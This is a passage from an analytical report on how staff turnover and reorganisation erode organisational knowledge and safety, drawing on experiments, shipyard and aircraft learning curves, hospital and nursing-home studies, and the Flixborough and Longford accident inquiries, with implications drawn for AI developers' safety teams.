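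Turnover did less harm on a complex origami task than on a simple one. The researchers thought this was because groups kept finding better methods for the complex task, so some of what a departing member knew was already out of date. Some of what departing staff know about AI safety tests could also be out of date, since the tests change often. But a newcomer can learn even complicated origami in an afternoon, so a group gains little by keeping an experienced member.

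Rao and Argote (2006) found that turnover did less damage in groups with defined roles and procedures than in groups without them. This fits Carley's simulation and adds evidence from real people. It supports giving each safety task a named owner and a standard method, at least where the task is regular enough to standardise.

Other experiments have separated what individuals know from how well they work together. In 1995 Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble radios. Some trained in groups of three and were tested with the same partners, while others trained alone and met their partners only at the test. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. They had developed transactive memory, a shared knowledge of who knew what, which let them divide up the work and trust the right person on each part.

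In a follow-up, the researchers trained people in groups and then shuffled them into new ones. The shuffled groups lost the advantage, even though every member had received the same training and nobody had left the experiment. This is the clearest evidence that breaking up a team can do harm by itself, and it gives AI developers a reason to count reorganisations as well as resignations. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, staff who moved to other groups kept their skills but no longer worked with their old colleagues.

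Changes in membership do not always matter. *Membership Matters* compared small groups with changing and stable attendance and found a difference on only one type of task, which asked members to reflect on how their own group worked. Groups with guests also reported spending more time on the task and less on conflict. A newcomer can evidently be useful, or at least harmless, when the work does not rely on shared history.

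Individuals also forget what they have learned, and keeping staff will not prevent this. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid participants spent four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical apparatus, then did it again up to 114 days later. How much they had learned and how long they had been away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. Only 31 people produced usable data, but the result implies that someone who has not performed an emergency procedure for a year, such as shutting down a misbehaving model, may need practice even if they have never changed jobs.

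### Measuring how fast experience fades

Factories offer longer records than laboratories. They usually become more efficient as they make more of a product, and researchers describe this with a learning curve, which relates the labour needed for each unit to past experience. The simplest version counts every unit ever made, however long ago. The version that allows for forgetting is

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

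where K(t) is usable experience in month t, q(t) is the month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of earlier experience that remains useful from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing fades.

A shipyard that launches ten ships a month with a λ of 0.75 has usable experience of 10 after the first month, 17.5 after the second and about 23 after the third. Its experience never gets past 40, because at that level it would lose ten ships' worth a month, as much as it gains. In general, K levels off at q/(1 − λ), which is four months' output when λ is 0.75 and 25 months' output when λ is 0.96.

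If the yard stops building, the share of its knowledge left after n months is λ^n. After a year, a company with a λ of 0.75 has about 3% left (0.75^12) and has to start again, while one with a λ of 0.96 still has about 61% (0.96^12).

The formula has no separate term for turnover. Turnover, individual forgetting, lost records and outdated methods all lower λ, so even an exact estimate of λ does not show how much knowledge a retention bonus would preserve.

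### Liberty ships

The value of 0.75 comes from the first well-known estimate. During the Second World War, American shipyards mass-produced a standard cargo vessel called the Liberty ship, and the hours needed to build each one fell steeply. Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the yards lost between 15% and 25% of their usable experience a month. They also tested whether hiring and departures explained changes in productivity, and found no significant effect. This may be because the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that novices could learn quickly.

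*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used more detailed records from the US National Archives and accounted for changes in the mix of ships. It found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which takes its figures from a book by César Hidalgo, puts the revised loss at 3% to 6% a month and says a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

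An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), linked much of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to new equipment and lower quality rather than to learning. It measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, which endangered the crew. A researcher who looked only at hours per ship would have concluded that the yard was getting better at its job. Managers of safety teams risk the same mistake if they judge the teams by how quickly they finish a round of testing.

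### Lockheed's airliners

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses unusually good data on the direct labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed completed between 1970 and 1984. Hours per plane fell as usual until plane 112, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose even as Lockheed's cumulative output grew, which a learning curve without forgetting cannot explain.

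Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and it laid off workers during slumps. When Benkard's model allowed experience to fade, the unexplained variation in labour hours fell by more than three quarters. The best estimate of λ, the share of experience retained each month, was 0.96. Doubling usable experience cut the labour for a plane by 35% to 40%. These figures imply that after a year without production, Lockheed would have needed roughly 36% to 43% more labour for the next plane.

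Benkard checked other explanations. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, around planes 148 to 150, but labour hours reached a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980, long after the strike had ended. A new version of the aircraft with a shorter fuselage arrived in 1978 and shared only about 70% of its production tasks with the older ones. Leaving this out of the calculation made forgetting look faster than it was. An AI developer that compared its testers' performance before and after a new generation of models could likewise blame staff departures for difficulties caused by the new technology.

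Benkard suspected that turnover caused much of the loss but had no employment records to test this. He based the suspicion partly on Lockheed's union contract, which gave existing staff first claim on any job that opened up. Each person who moved left another vacancy, so one opening could move as many as ten people. During layoffs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones. Most of these moves were turnover without attrition, so Lockheed may have lost experience by moving workers between jobs within the company.

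Other economists doubt that forgetting was so large. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, argued that high estimates may reflect factors missing from the models. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that production costs for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line during the strikes, so the plants kept people who knew how to build the aircraft.

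Strikes are short and the same workers usually come back, so a quick recovery is weak evidence about permanent departures. The explanation for the recovery is more useful, because if supervisors and managers preserved the knowledge during the strike, an organisation should worry most about losing them. Managers stay during a strike, but the departures from AI safety teams that made the news were largely of leaders and specialists.

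### Ambulance crews and the share due to turnover

To separate turnover from other causes of forgetting, researchers need to know who did each job and when each person left. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had this information for ambulance crews in Mississippi. They reconstructed each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 runs to injured patients between 1991 and 2005. For 2001 to 2005, they measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so companies could not distort the comparison by reserving hard cases for their best crews.

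David and Brachet first treated each company as a single unit and found that it kept about 70% of its usable experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves 24% after a year. They then separated the experience of paramedics who stay, of which the company keeps a share λ each quarter, from the experience of those who leave, of which it keeps a smaller share γ. If newcomers' recent experience is worth as much as anyone else's, turnover accounts for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the loss, and the fading of individual skills accounts for the rest.

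In the version of their analysis with the most controls, which compares each area with itself over time, λ was 0.77 and γ was 0.37. Turnover therefore explains about 64% of the loss and fading skills 36%, close to the two-to-one ratio that David and Brachet report. At these rates, after four quarters a company retains about 35% of the experience of a paramedic who stayed and 2% of the experience of one who left.

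A study that measures only the rate of departures can miss the effect of losing experienced staff. When David and Brachet added only this rate to the company-level calculation and compared each area with itself, departures had no detectable effect. The rate counts every departure equally, even though a company loses more experience when a veteran leaves than when a recruit does. This weakens the Liberty ship finding that turnover did not matter, since that study also relied on rates. Attrition figures for AI developers may mislead for the same reason.

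Ambulance work probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because a paramedic at the roadside cannot consult colleagues or files for long, whereas a safety researcher usually can. But a large ambulance company has many paramedics who do the same job, while an AI developer may have only one person who understands a particular test.

| Setting | Usable experience kept each month | Left after a year without new experience | Role of turnover |
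|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 75–85% | 3–14% | No significant effect of hiring and departure rates |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly all | Examined, but David and Brachet call the evidence across studies mixed |
| L-1011 airliners, Benkard | 96% | 61% | Suspected, not measured |
| Ambulance crews, David and Brachet | About 89% | 24% | About twice the effect of fading skills |

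Estimates of how quickly organisations forget vary too widely to be used to derive a figure for AI developers. The rate depends on the organisation's work, and the estimate also depends on what the researcher can control for.

### How long lessons from failures last

Organisations that build ships and planes or run ambulances gain routine experience steadily. Safety also depends on what an organisation remembers of its failures, which are rarer and more memorable. Peter Madsen's 2009 study of American coal mines found that mines learned from their own disasters, and from those at other mines, how to prevent more. A company can therefore learn from accidents elsewhere, provided someone there pays attention to them.

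In a 2010 study, Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations launching satellites and other payloads into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Of the settings covered here, this is the closest to frontier AI, because launches are rare, expensive and take specialists months to prepare. The finding suggests that a company's average λ understates how long the lessons of a serious incident will last. A developer whose launches have all gone well may therefore have little of the most durable kind of knowledge.

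Even those lessons do not last on their own. In a 2015 study, Pamela Haunschild and colleagues found that drug makers swung back and forth between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. Companies concentrated on safety after a serious error and made fewer errors, but the errors returned as their attention drifted. This can happen with no change of staff, so retaining everyone who lived through an incident would not be enough. Someone also has to keep attention on safety, which is harder once the people who felt its urgency have left.

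### Rare disasters and research work

Methods that work for 250 aircraft or 600,000 ambulance runs fail for catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose turnover doubled the chance of a disastrous model launch from 1% to 2%. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 launches by stable teams and another 2,300 by teams that had lost people. A record of 20 launches without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a risk as high as 14% per launch.

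Researchers can study small errors because they happen more often than large ones, but they then have to assume that the same weaknesses cause both. A convenient measure can be badly misleading. At Calship, labour hours per Liberty ship were falling while fractures became more likely.

The tasks in these studies are also unlike research. Folding paper, riveting a fuselage and driving to hospital are repeated tasks with a known right result. A safety researcher may have to invent a test for a behaviour no one has seen before, and may not be able to tell for months whether the work has succeeded. An AI developer could still borrow the design of the origami experiment. It could plant a known fault in a model, give the model to experienced testers and to their replacements, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

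## Statistical studies of turnover, accidents and deaths

Disasters are too rare to compare statistically, but deaths in hospitals, pressure sores in nursing homes and injuries in factories are common enough. Employers' payroll records show who left and when. Researchers can match these records with counts of deaths and injuries across hundreds or thousands of organisations to check whether those that lose more staff do more harm. Unlike the experimenters with their origami groups, they cannot decide who leaves.

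### Pooled results on turnover and performance

Three meta-analyses published in 2013 pooled the results of earlier studies on how staff turnover relates to an organisation's performance. Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw found a correlation of about −0.15, while Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, found −0.03 across 48 samples. The third analysis, by Angela Heavey and colleagues, also covered the causes of turnover. Only 29 studies appeared in all three analyses, and more than 90 papers appeared in just one. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, therefore combined the three collections and added newer work, for a total of 159 studies. The 121 that measured performance gave an average correlation of −0.04.

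Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that performance tends to be lower where turnover is higher. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with turnover, which is about 2% for −0.15. If 200 companies were divided into two halves by turnover, a correlation of −0.15 would mean that about 55 of the 100 high-turnover companies performed below the median, compared with 45 of the 100 low-turnover ones. With −0.04, the figures would be about 51 and 49. Nobody could notice either difference from inside one company. A study would need about 350 organisations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of −0.15 and about 4,900 to detect one of −0.04, and there are far fewer than 350 frontier AI developers.

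The results behind this average differ widely by kind of staff and kind of performance. The last column below shows the same calculation for 100 high-turnover organisations, assuming that turnover and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Studies pooled | Average correlation | High-turnover organisations below the median |
|---|---|---|
| All studies of performance | −0.04 | 51 |
| Turnover of non-supervisory staff | −0.05 | 52 |
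| Turnover of managers | −0.14 | 54 |
| Hospitals and health care | −0.09 | 53 |
| Service quality | −0.22 | 57 |
| Innovation | −0.23 | 57 |
| Quality and safety (2013 analysis) | −0.12 | 54 |

The last row comes closest to a pooled result for safety, but it combines accidents with the quality of products and services. For the larger analysis, Hancock and colleagues searched for studies of accident rates, but they grouped all outcomes into productivity, company performance and customer outcomes, and so reported no separate figure for accidents. The result for innovation may be just as relevant to AI developers, because their safety researchers have to keep inventing new tests.

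March's simulation suggested that moderate turnover could be better than none. If real organisations behave that way, performance should rise and then fall as turnover increases, in an inverted U. Hancock and colleagues tested for this by adding the square of turnover to the calculation for 35 studies whose authors supplied the necessary data. The squared term had an average correlation of +0.004 with performance. A positive squared term bends a line upwards, so it is hard to accept their reading of this result as a sign of an inverted U. Combined with a negative overall link, a positive term would mean that each further departure does slightly less harm than the one before. The effect is also so small that it explains almost none of the variation in performance. These data give an AI developer no reason to aim for a particular level of turnover.

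### A monthly comparison within English hospitals

A small correlation can still matter if the outcome is death and the population is large. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) uses matched payroll and patient records from all 148 acute hospital trusts in England. A trust is a National Health Service (NHS) organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The data run from April 2010 to March 2019, with yearly records on 236,000 nurses, 41,800 senior doctors and 8.1 million patients.

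Moscelli and colleagues defined a trust's turnover as the share of its nurses or senior doctors who moved to another NHS hospital or left NHS hospitals altogether each month. This is attrition in the strict sense because it excludes nurses who only change wards. On average, trusts lost 2.35% of their nurses and 2.45% of their senior doctors a month, or between a quarter and a third of each group a year.

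To keep bad management from distorting the result, Moscelli and colleagues compared each trust with itself. In simplified form, their model is

Q(m) = β1 × N(m−1) + β2 × D(m−1) + staff numbers + trust's average for the year + season + chance

where Q(m) is the percentage of patients admitted in month m who died within 30 days, in hospital or elsewhere. N(m−1) and D(m−1) are the turnover of nurses and senior doctors in the month before. The researchers adjusted Q for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. They estimated β1 and β2, which show how much the death rate changes when turnover goes up by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

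If a trust that normally loses 2.35% of its nurses a month loses 3.56% in February, the increase is one standard deviation, or about 20 extra nurses at an average trust. This counts as evidence of a link between turnover and deaths if the death rate among March's patients is then higher than usual for that trust in that year and season. The comparison removes the effect of anything that stays the same at the trust all year, such as its buildings, its debts or a poor board. It also rules out the possibility that March's deaths caused February's resignations.

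| Outcome within 30 days | Average risk | Change with nurse turnover, in percentage points | Change with senior doctor turnover, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all admissions | 2.69% | +0.035 (0.024 to 0.045) | +0.014 (0.005 to 0.024) |
| Death, emergency admissions | 4.09% | +0.052 (0.037 to 0.067) | +0.019 (0.006 to 0.033) |
| Death, planned admissions | 0.47% | +0.004 (−0.009 to 0.016) | −0.002 (−0.009 to 0.005) |
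| Emergency readmission after planned treatment | 6.34% | −0.013 (−0.051 to 0.025) | +0.017 (−0.014 to 0.047) |

The changes are for a rise of one standard deviation in turnover, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first row shows 35 more deaths per 100,000 admissions when nurse turnover rises by this amount, and 14 more when senior doctor turnover does. About 2,690 of every 100,000 patients usually die, so these are increases of 1.3% and 0.5%. The article's statement that the increase for nurses is 8.89% of the usual risk is an arithmetical error, since its own regressions give 1.3%. If nurse turnover rose by one standard deviation at every trust in the same month, the estimate would imply 239 more deaths across England. However, after the researchers removed each trust's yearly average and seasonal effects, the correlation between nurse turnover and the death rate was only 0.063.

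Neither nurse nor doctor turnover had a significant link with deaths after planned admissions. Moscelli and colleagues think this is because emergency patients are at much greater risk. Turnover may still affect deaths after planned admissions, though. The risk of death for these patients is 0.47%, so a 1.3% increase would add only 0.006 percentage points, well within the range that the study could not rule out. The result for readmissions is firmer, at least for nurses. A 1.3% increase there would add 0.08 points, and the study rules out any increase above 0.025 points.

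The model also controls for how many nurses and senior doctors each trust employed, so the findings do not simply reflect small hospitals or long-standing shortages. But it uses the staff count for the earlier month, which may still include people who were about to leave. The extra deaths could therefore come from unfilled shifts, as well as from lost knowledge or disrupted teamwork.

Some of the additional results are useful for judging how departures might do harm:

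- The link between turnover and deaths from all causes was nearly twice as strong when the researchers averaged turnover over nine months, but it was no longer significant over twelve. Hospitals may need most of a year to recover.
- For nurses, moves to other hospitals and exits from the NHS both mattered. For senior doctors, only moves to other hospitals had a significant link with deaths.
- Senior doctors' departures had a significant link with deaths only at trusts that usually lost few of them. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that an unexpected loss is a bigger shock to such a trust. A safety team that has been stable for years might likewise be the least prepared for a resignation.

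The main results held after further controls for local deprivation, hospital mergers and 142 groups of diagnoses, but Moscelli and colleagues describe them only as associations. They could not tell whether a patient died because a particular nurse had left, and they warn that other causes could explain the pattern. Comparing a trust with itself within a year does not control for a crisis that lasts a few months. For example, a severe winter could exhaust nurses in December, lead them to leave in February and still be causing patient deaths in March.

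One odd result shows that this concern is realistic. When the researchers added turnover among higher specialist trainees, who are doctors in the later stages of training, higher turnover was associated with fewer deaths. They suggested that this was because teaching hospitals have more trainees and better facilities. But hospitals rarely gain or lose teaching status within a year, so the model should already have removed its effect. Trainees change hospitals on a timetable, which probably coincides with healthier months in a way that the seasonal controls did not fully capture.

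### Nursing homes

American nursing homes must submit daily payroll records to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that rates them, and these records allow detailed measures of turnover. *High Nursing Staff Turnover In Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (2021) used 492 million nurse shifts at 15,645 homes to calculate annual turnover weighted by hours worked, so that a full-time nurse counts more than someone who covers an occasional weekend. Abt Global's *Association Between Staff Turnover and Nursing Home Quality* found average annual turnover of about 44% for registered nurses and 46% for all nursing staff across 13,631 homes.

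As in the hospital study, the most useful comparisons are within the same nursing home over time. *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (2023) took this approach, and its abstract warns that comparisons between homes are highly prone to confounding. When turnover at a home rose by ten percentage points, inspectors issued more citations and its quality scores got worse, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *High Nursing Home Staff Turnover Yields Poorer Care Quality*.

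Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, estimate the links between turnover and ten measures of quality. A one standard deviation increase in turnover was associated with about 8% higher odds that long-stay residents would need more help with daily activities or become less able to move around, and about 7% higher odds of pressure sores. Short-stay patients had only 2.5% higher odds of returning to hospital, and turnover had almost no link with antipsychotic use among long-stay residents. The analysis accounted for each home's size, ownership, reliance on contract staff and local population.

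Petterson and colleagues mainly studied how CMS counts turnover. The agency leaves out anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in the first 90 days, which by 2022–2023 excluded 45% of new hires. When they counted everyone, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the national ranking, but the links between turnover and quality hardly changed. The definition can therefore change how stable a particular home looks without affecting the general finding that higher turnover goes with somewhat worse care. Rankings of AI developers by staff retention could be just as sensitive to definitions.

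Payroll records also help to separate departures from understaffing. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*, define staffing instability as the share of days when nursing hours per resident are at least 20% below the home's average. Poor shift planning can cause such days even when nobody leaves, and a home with high turnover can avoid them by hiring replacements in time. They cite a study that included average staffing, turnover and instability in the same models of ten quality measures, and found that turnover and instability were only weakly correlated and that each was separately linked to quality. This suggests that replacing staff promptly removes only some of the harm. Residents with dementia, for example, may become anxious when strangers look after them, even if the home has enough staff.

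Akosa Antwi and Bowblis (2018), in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality*, tried to estimate the causal effect of turnover by using the unemployment rate as what economists call an instrument. They studied California nursing homes between 2005 and 2011, when unemployment varied widely. Nurses are less likely to resign when other jobs are scarce, and no single home controls the local unemployment rate. If care improves when higher unemployment reduces turnover, the improvement should not be due to better management at particular homes.

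Akosa Antwi and Bowblis estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in nurse turnover led inspectors to find 1.8 more deficiencies in nursing homes. An earlier version of the paper (2016) put the number at 2.2, an increase of 19.3%, and reported that an ordinary comparison would have shown an increase of only 1%. According to the Upjohn Institute's *When nurses leave nursing homes, patient care suffers even more than suspected*, turnover may also have raised the death rate, but that result was not statistically significant.

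Confounding can hide the harm from turnover, which may help explain the gap between 1% and 19%, although critics usually expect it to exaggerate the harm. A good home that dismisses careless workers will have both high turnover and good care, which makes turnover look harmless in a simple comparison. But the instrument is valid only if unemployment affects care solely through turnover. Recessions also bring better-qualified applicants, and the method would count any resulting improvement as an effect of lower turnover. The true effect could therefore be well below 19% and still be much larger than 1%.

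### New workers, truck drivers and trainee doctors

Replacements are new to the job, and new workers get hurt more often. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* (Huizinga, Davis and colleagues, 2019) summarises several decades of studies in which injuries were most frequent in the first months of employment. Among American loggers, the rate of compensation claims in the first two months was more than double the later rate. Across a range of industries and types of injury, workers in their first month also had much higher rates of claims involving lost working days than those with more than a year in the job.

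Some widely quoted figures are less informative because they give new workers' share of injuries, which depends on how many workers are new. In mining, 28% of more than 86,000 injuries between 1995 and 2004 happened to people in their first year. Evemy, in a review for the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, cites a figure of 40% for workplaces in general. If 28% of miners were in their first year, the mining figure would mean newcomers were no more likely than anyone else to be hurt.

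Turnover leads to injuries among newcomers even if the people who left had no special knowledge. A logging company could reduce these injuries by training its recruits better, even if it retained no experienced loggers. Most of these accidents also hurt only the newcomer. A novice tester at an AI developer is unlikely to get hurt, and the danger is that the tester will miss a mistake that harms other people.

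Workers who change jobs often can also differ from those who stay in ways that affect safety. Loren Staplin and Kenneth Gish reported in 2005 that interstate truck drivers who often changed employers were more likely to crash. An unfamiliar truck or route may be part of the reason, but careless drivers may also keep losing jobs because of their driving. In that case, persuading them to stay with one company would not make the roads safer.

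The yearly changeover of junior doctors avoids this problem because its date is fixed. In England, newly qualified doctors start work on the first Wednesday in August. In a 2009 study, Min Hua Jen and colleagues compared emergency patients admitted that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July, over several years. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the August group had 6% higher odds of dying in hospital within a week. The result was only just statistically significant. Bad management cannot have caused it, since the changeover happens everywhere at once. But the study measures the effect of novices arriving and whole teams changing at the same time, so it is much weaker evidence about a hospital that loses one experienced specialist and keeps everyone else.

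### Injuries that come before departures

Injuries can also cause workers to leave. Huizinga and colleagues followed 3,752 newly hired hourly workers at a household appliance factory in the American Midwest, 31% of whom left within 60 days. The researchers matched personnel records with visits to the factory's health centre, using the dates to make sure that the injury came first. Workers who had visited with an injury were about 2.6 times as likely to leave on any given day as those who had not (hazard ratio 2.58, 95% confidence interval 2.12 to 3.15).

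The link was generally stronger for dismissals than for resignations. The union agreement did not protect workers during their 60-day probation, so the factory may have found it easier to dismiss those who were hurt. Clumsy or careless workers may also have been more likely to get injured and to lose their jobs. Whatever the reason, a researcher who compared only total injuries with total departures at this factory could mistake a consequence of injuries for their cause.

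Turnover and injuries can also increase each other. Injured workers leave, the factory replaces them with novices, and the novices have more injuries. Finding that injuries lead to departures therefore does not disprove that departures lead to injuries.

In *Workplace injury rates and firm-level turnover in Montana's oil and gas industry*, Bradley, Brennan and Wagner (2019) used data that could partly separate departures from hiring. They studied 296 employers from 2010 to 2015, when an oil boom made it easy for workers to change jobs. For each quarter they calculated the separation rate, which counts only people leaving, and total turnover, which also counts new hires. Companies had higher total turnover in quarters with more injuries, but injuries and separations were not significantly linked. Since only total turnover includes hiring, the likeliest explanation is that new workers were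 getting hurt, although Bradley and colleagues say this needs further study.

Severe injuries were different, with the separation rate 3.3 percentage points higher in a quarter when a worker was hurt badly enough to miss work. At an average company with 26 employees, that is less than one extra departure, probably the injured worker. There was little sign that colleagues left out of fear. In AI, by contrast, several people have resigned publicly over dangers to the world at large, so oil workers may be a poor guide to how safety researchers react.

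Evemy's review of 61 articles found much more research on how safety affects voluntary resignations than on how resignations affect safety. Many of the articles link resignations to burnout, a poor safety culture or leaders who neglect safety. Her discussion of how resignations affect safety is short. It relies on general arguments and the share of injuries that happen to new workers, and cites no study that compares accident rates. She excluded research on patient safety, which contains most of the evidence on harm from turnover.

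The pooled results also allow a rough test of whether bad management alone could explain the link between turnover and performance. Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.09 between management quality and turnover. If two things are connected only through a common cause, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with that cause. If departures did no harm, management quality would therefore have to correlate with performance at about 0.44, which is strong but not absurd, to produce the overall figure of −0.04 (−0.09 × 0.44 ≈ −0.04). To produce Park and Shaw's −0.15 in the same way, that correlation would have to be above 1, which is impossible. However, studies often measure management quality through staff surveys, and a better measure might show a stronger link with turnover.

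Pooled studies of different designs give mixed evidence on the same question. Those that measured performance after turnover found an average correlation of −0.17, which fits the idea that departures do damage later. Those that followed organisations over time found the weakest correlation, too small to distinguish from zero, as one would expect if lasting differences between organisations, such as the quality of management, explained much of the correlation in the other studies. The hospital study is more persuasive than most of the pooled studies because it removes the effect of such differences and still finds more deaths.

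Departures may also lead to more departures. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other personnel changes at the same organisation, which they interpreted as contagion. But those changes included transfers, dismissals and different measures of turnover, all of which could rise together under a bad manager. The correlation is therefore too ambiguous to support a prediction that one resignation from a safety team will set off others.

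### Specialists and leaders

The hospital figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths associated with each departure. An average trust admitted about 4,600 patients a month, so 35 extra deaths per 100,000 admissions would be about 1.6 deaths a month at one trust. This was associated with about 20 extra nurses leaving, or one death for every 13 nurses. For senior doctors, the estimate is one death for every 10 who leave, with a plausible range from 6 to 29. The headline figures link nurse turnover to more deaths mainly because trusts employ almost five times as many nurses as senior doctors. Losing one senior doctor may do at least as much harm as losing one nurse.

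These numbers make it likely that losing front-line specialists does some harm where the work is urgent and continuous, even if the number of staff stays roughly the same. They do not give a rate for AI safety teams. A specialist in one developer's own tests is harder to replace than a hospital consultant, whose successor has passed the same examinations and treats the same diseases. But a developer can postpone a launch while a new specialist settles in, which a ward cannot do with its emergencies.

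The evidence on leaders is less consistent. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.14 for managers' turnover (confidence interval −0.19 to −0.09), compared with −0.05 for non-supervisory staff. In the smaller 2013 analysis, the figure for managers was −0.08. Losing managers may do more harm because each coordinates many people and remembers why past decisions were made. But companies also dismiss managers when results are poor, and most of the pooled studies measured commercial performance rather than safety.

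Evidence from nursing homes bears more directly on safety. Abt Global found that homes lost an average of one administrator each, the person who runs the home, during the year it studied. CMS gives administrator turnover up to 30 of the 380 points in its staffing rating, according to Mukamel and colleagues. In 2001 Nicholas Castle, a health services researcher, linked administrator turnover to poorer care, including more pressure sores. His study compared different homes, so it could not rule out that administrators were leaving homes that already gave poor care.

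Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun studied English NHS hospitals and found that changing the chief executive had little effect on a hospital's performance. This does not necessarily contradict Castle's result. A nursing home administrator works in the same building as the residents and may know most of the staff, while several layers of managers and senior doctors separate a hospital's chief executive from the wards. Those managers and doctors can carry on much as before under a new chief executive, and they may also hinder one who wants to improve things.

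How much a leader's departure affects safety may therefore depend on how closely the leader is involved in the work. At an AI developer, the head of a small testing team who reviews results personally is more like the administrator, and the chief executive is more like the head of a hospital trust. The comparison does not hold for model releases, because an AI developer's leaders can decide to release a model against its testers' advice. None of these studies measured such a decision, so they cannot show how much it matters who makes it.

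## Accident investigations that found lost staff or changing leaders

Accident investigators examine individual decisions, which statistical studies of departures and deaths do not. They question witnesses, read company files and test wreckage to work out who made which decisions and what they did not know. In five accidents between 1974 and 2024, they found that a specialist was missing or that the people or posts in charge kept changing.

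### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England and killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room. The owner, Nypro, made a raw material for nylon by passing cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, through a chain of six hot, pressurised reactors. The fifth reactor had cracked in March, so Nypro removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Two months later the pipe ruptured, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded.

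Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and the company was still looking for a replacement. Meanwhile, the services engineer was coordinating the department. His background was electrical, and the court of inquiry thought Nypro should not have given him the job "even for a short while". The two most senior managers were chemical engineers. This left nobody on site with enough mechanical training and authority to deal with an unusual engineering problem and insist on the necessary precautions, the court explained in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

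The pipe was such a problem, but the managers who met the morning after the leak treated it as routine plumbing. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe needed bends. At each end it joined a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand. The pressure inside pushed on each bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends were out of line, these forces did not cancel out. They tended to turn the pipe, which put a sideways load of about 2.8 tonnes on each bellows, and bellows are not meant to take any sideways load.

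The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody tested the pipe under pressure before fitting it. Nobody read the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained with diagrams that two bellows in the same pipe must not be out of line without proper support. The necessary knowledge was in print, but Nypro had no one who would have realised they needed to look it up.

The court concluded that if a qualified works engineer with enough status had filled the vacancy, that engineer would have kept the plant shut until Nypro had inspected the other five reactors and found the cause of the crack. The inspection would have made the pipe safer only indirectly, by taking several days and so removing the rush to design it. The court believed, "although we cannot be certain", that with more time somebody would have noticed at least some of the problems and prevented the disaster.

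Nypro had other weaknesses besides the vacancy. The company knew its engineering department was weak and had brought in an adviser, J. F. Hughes of the National Coal Board, before the works engineer left. Staff could have called Hughes about the pipe, but nobody did. The area engineer was the only person at the meeting who was seriously worried about restarting, but he was overworked and preoccupied with the crack and removing the reactor. Everyone also wanted to resume production quickly. The court found that this made them overlook the danger, though it did not think anyone had knowingly taken a risk.

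The court recommended that, when a post is vacant, companies take special care over decisions its holder would normally make or advise on. It also recommended that senior managers know how much work each person has and whether that person is competent to do it, and that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. Engineers now call this kind of control management of change. Richard Mundy, a chemical engineer, notes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that it was not widely appreciated in 1974.

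### Longford, 1998

At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, a flow of warm oil stopped for a long time on 25 September 1998, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. The exchanger broke when staff restarted the flow, and the resulting explosion killed two employees and seriously injured eight, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. Gas supplies failed across Victoria, affecting about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

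In 1992, Esso moved the Longford plant's engineers to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, adds that the jobs of operators and maintenance staff changed between 1993 and 1997. Each shift lasted 12 hours and had one supervisor. The engineers' move was not attrition, because they still worked for Esso and plant staff could ask them for help.

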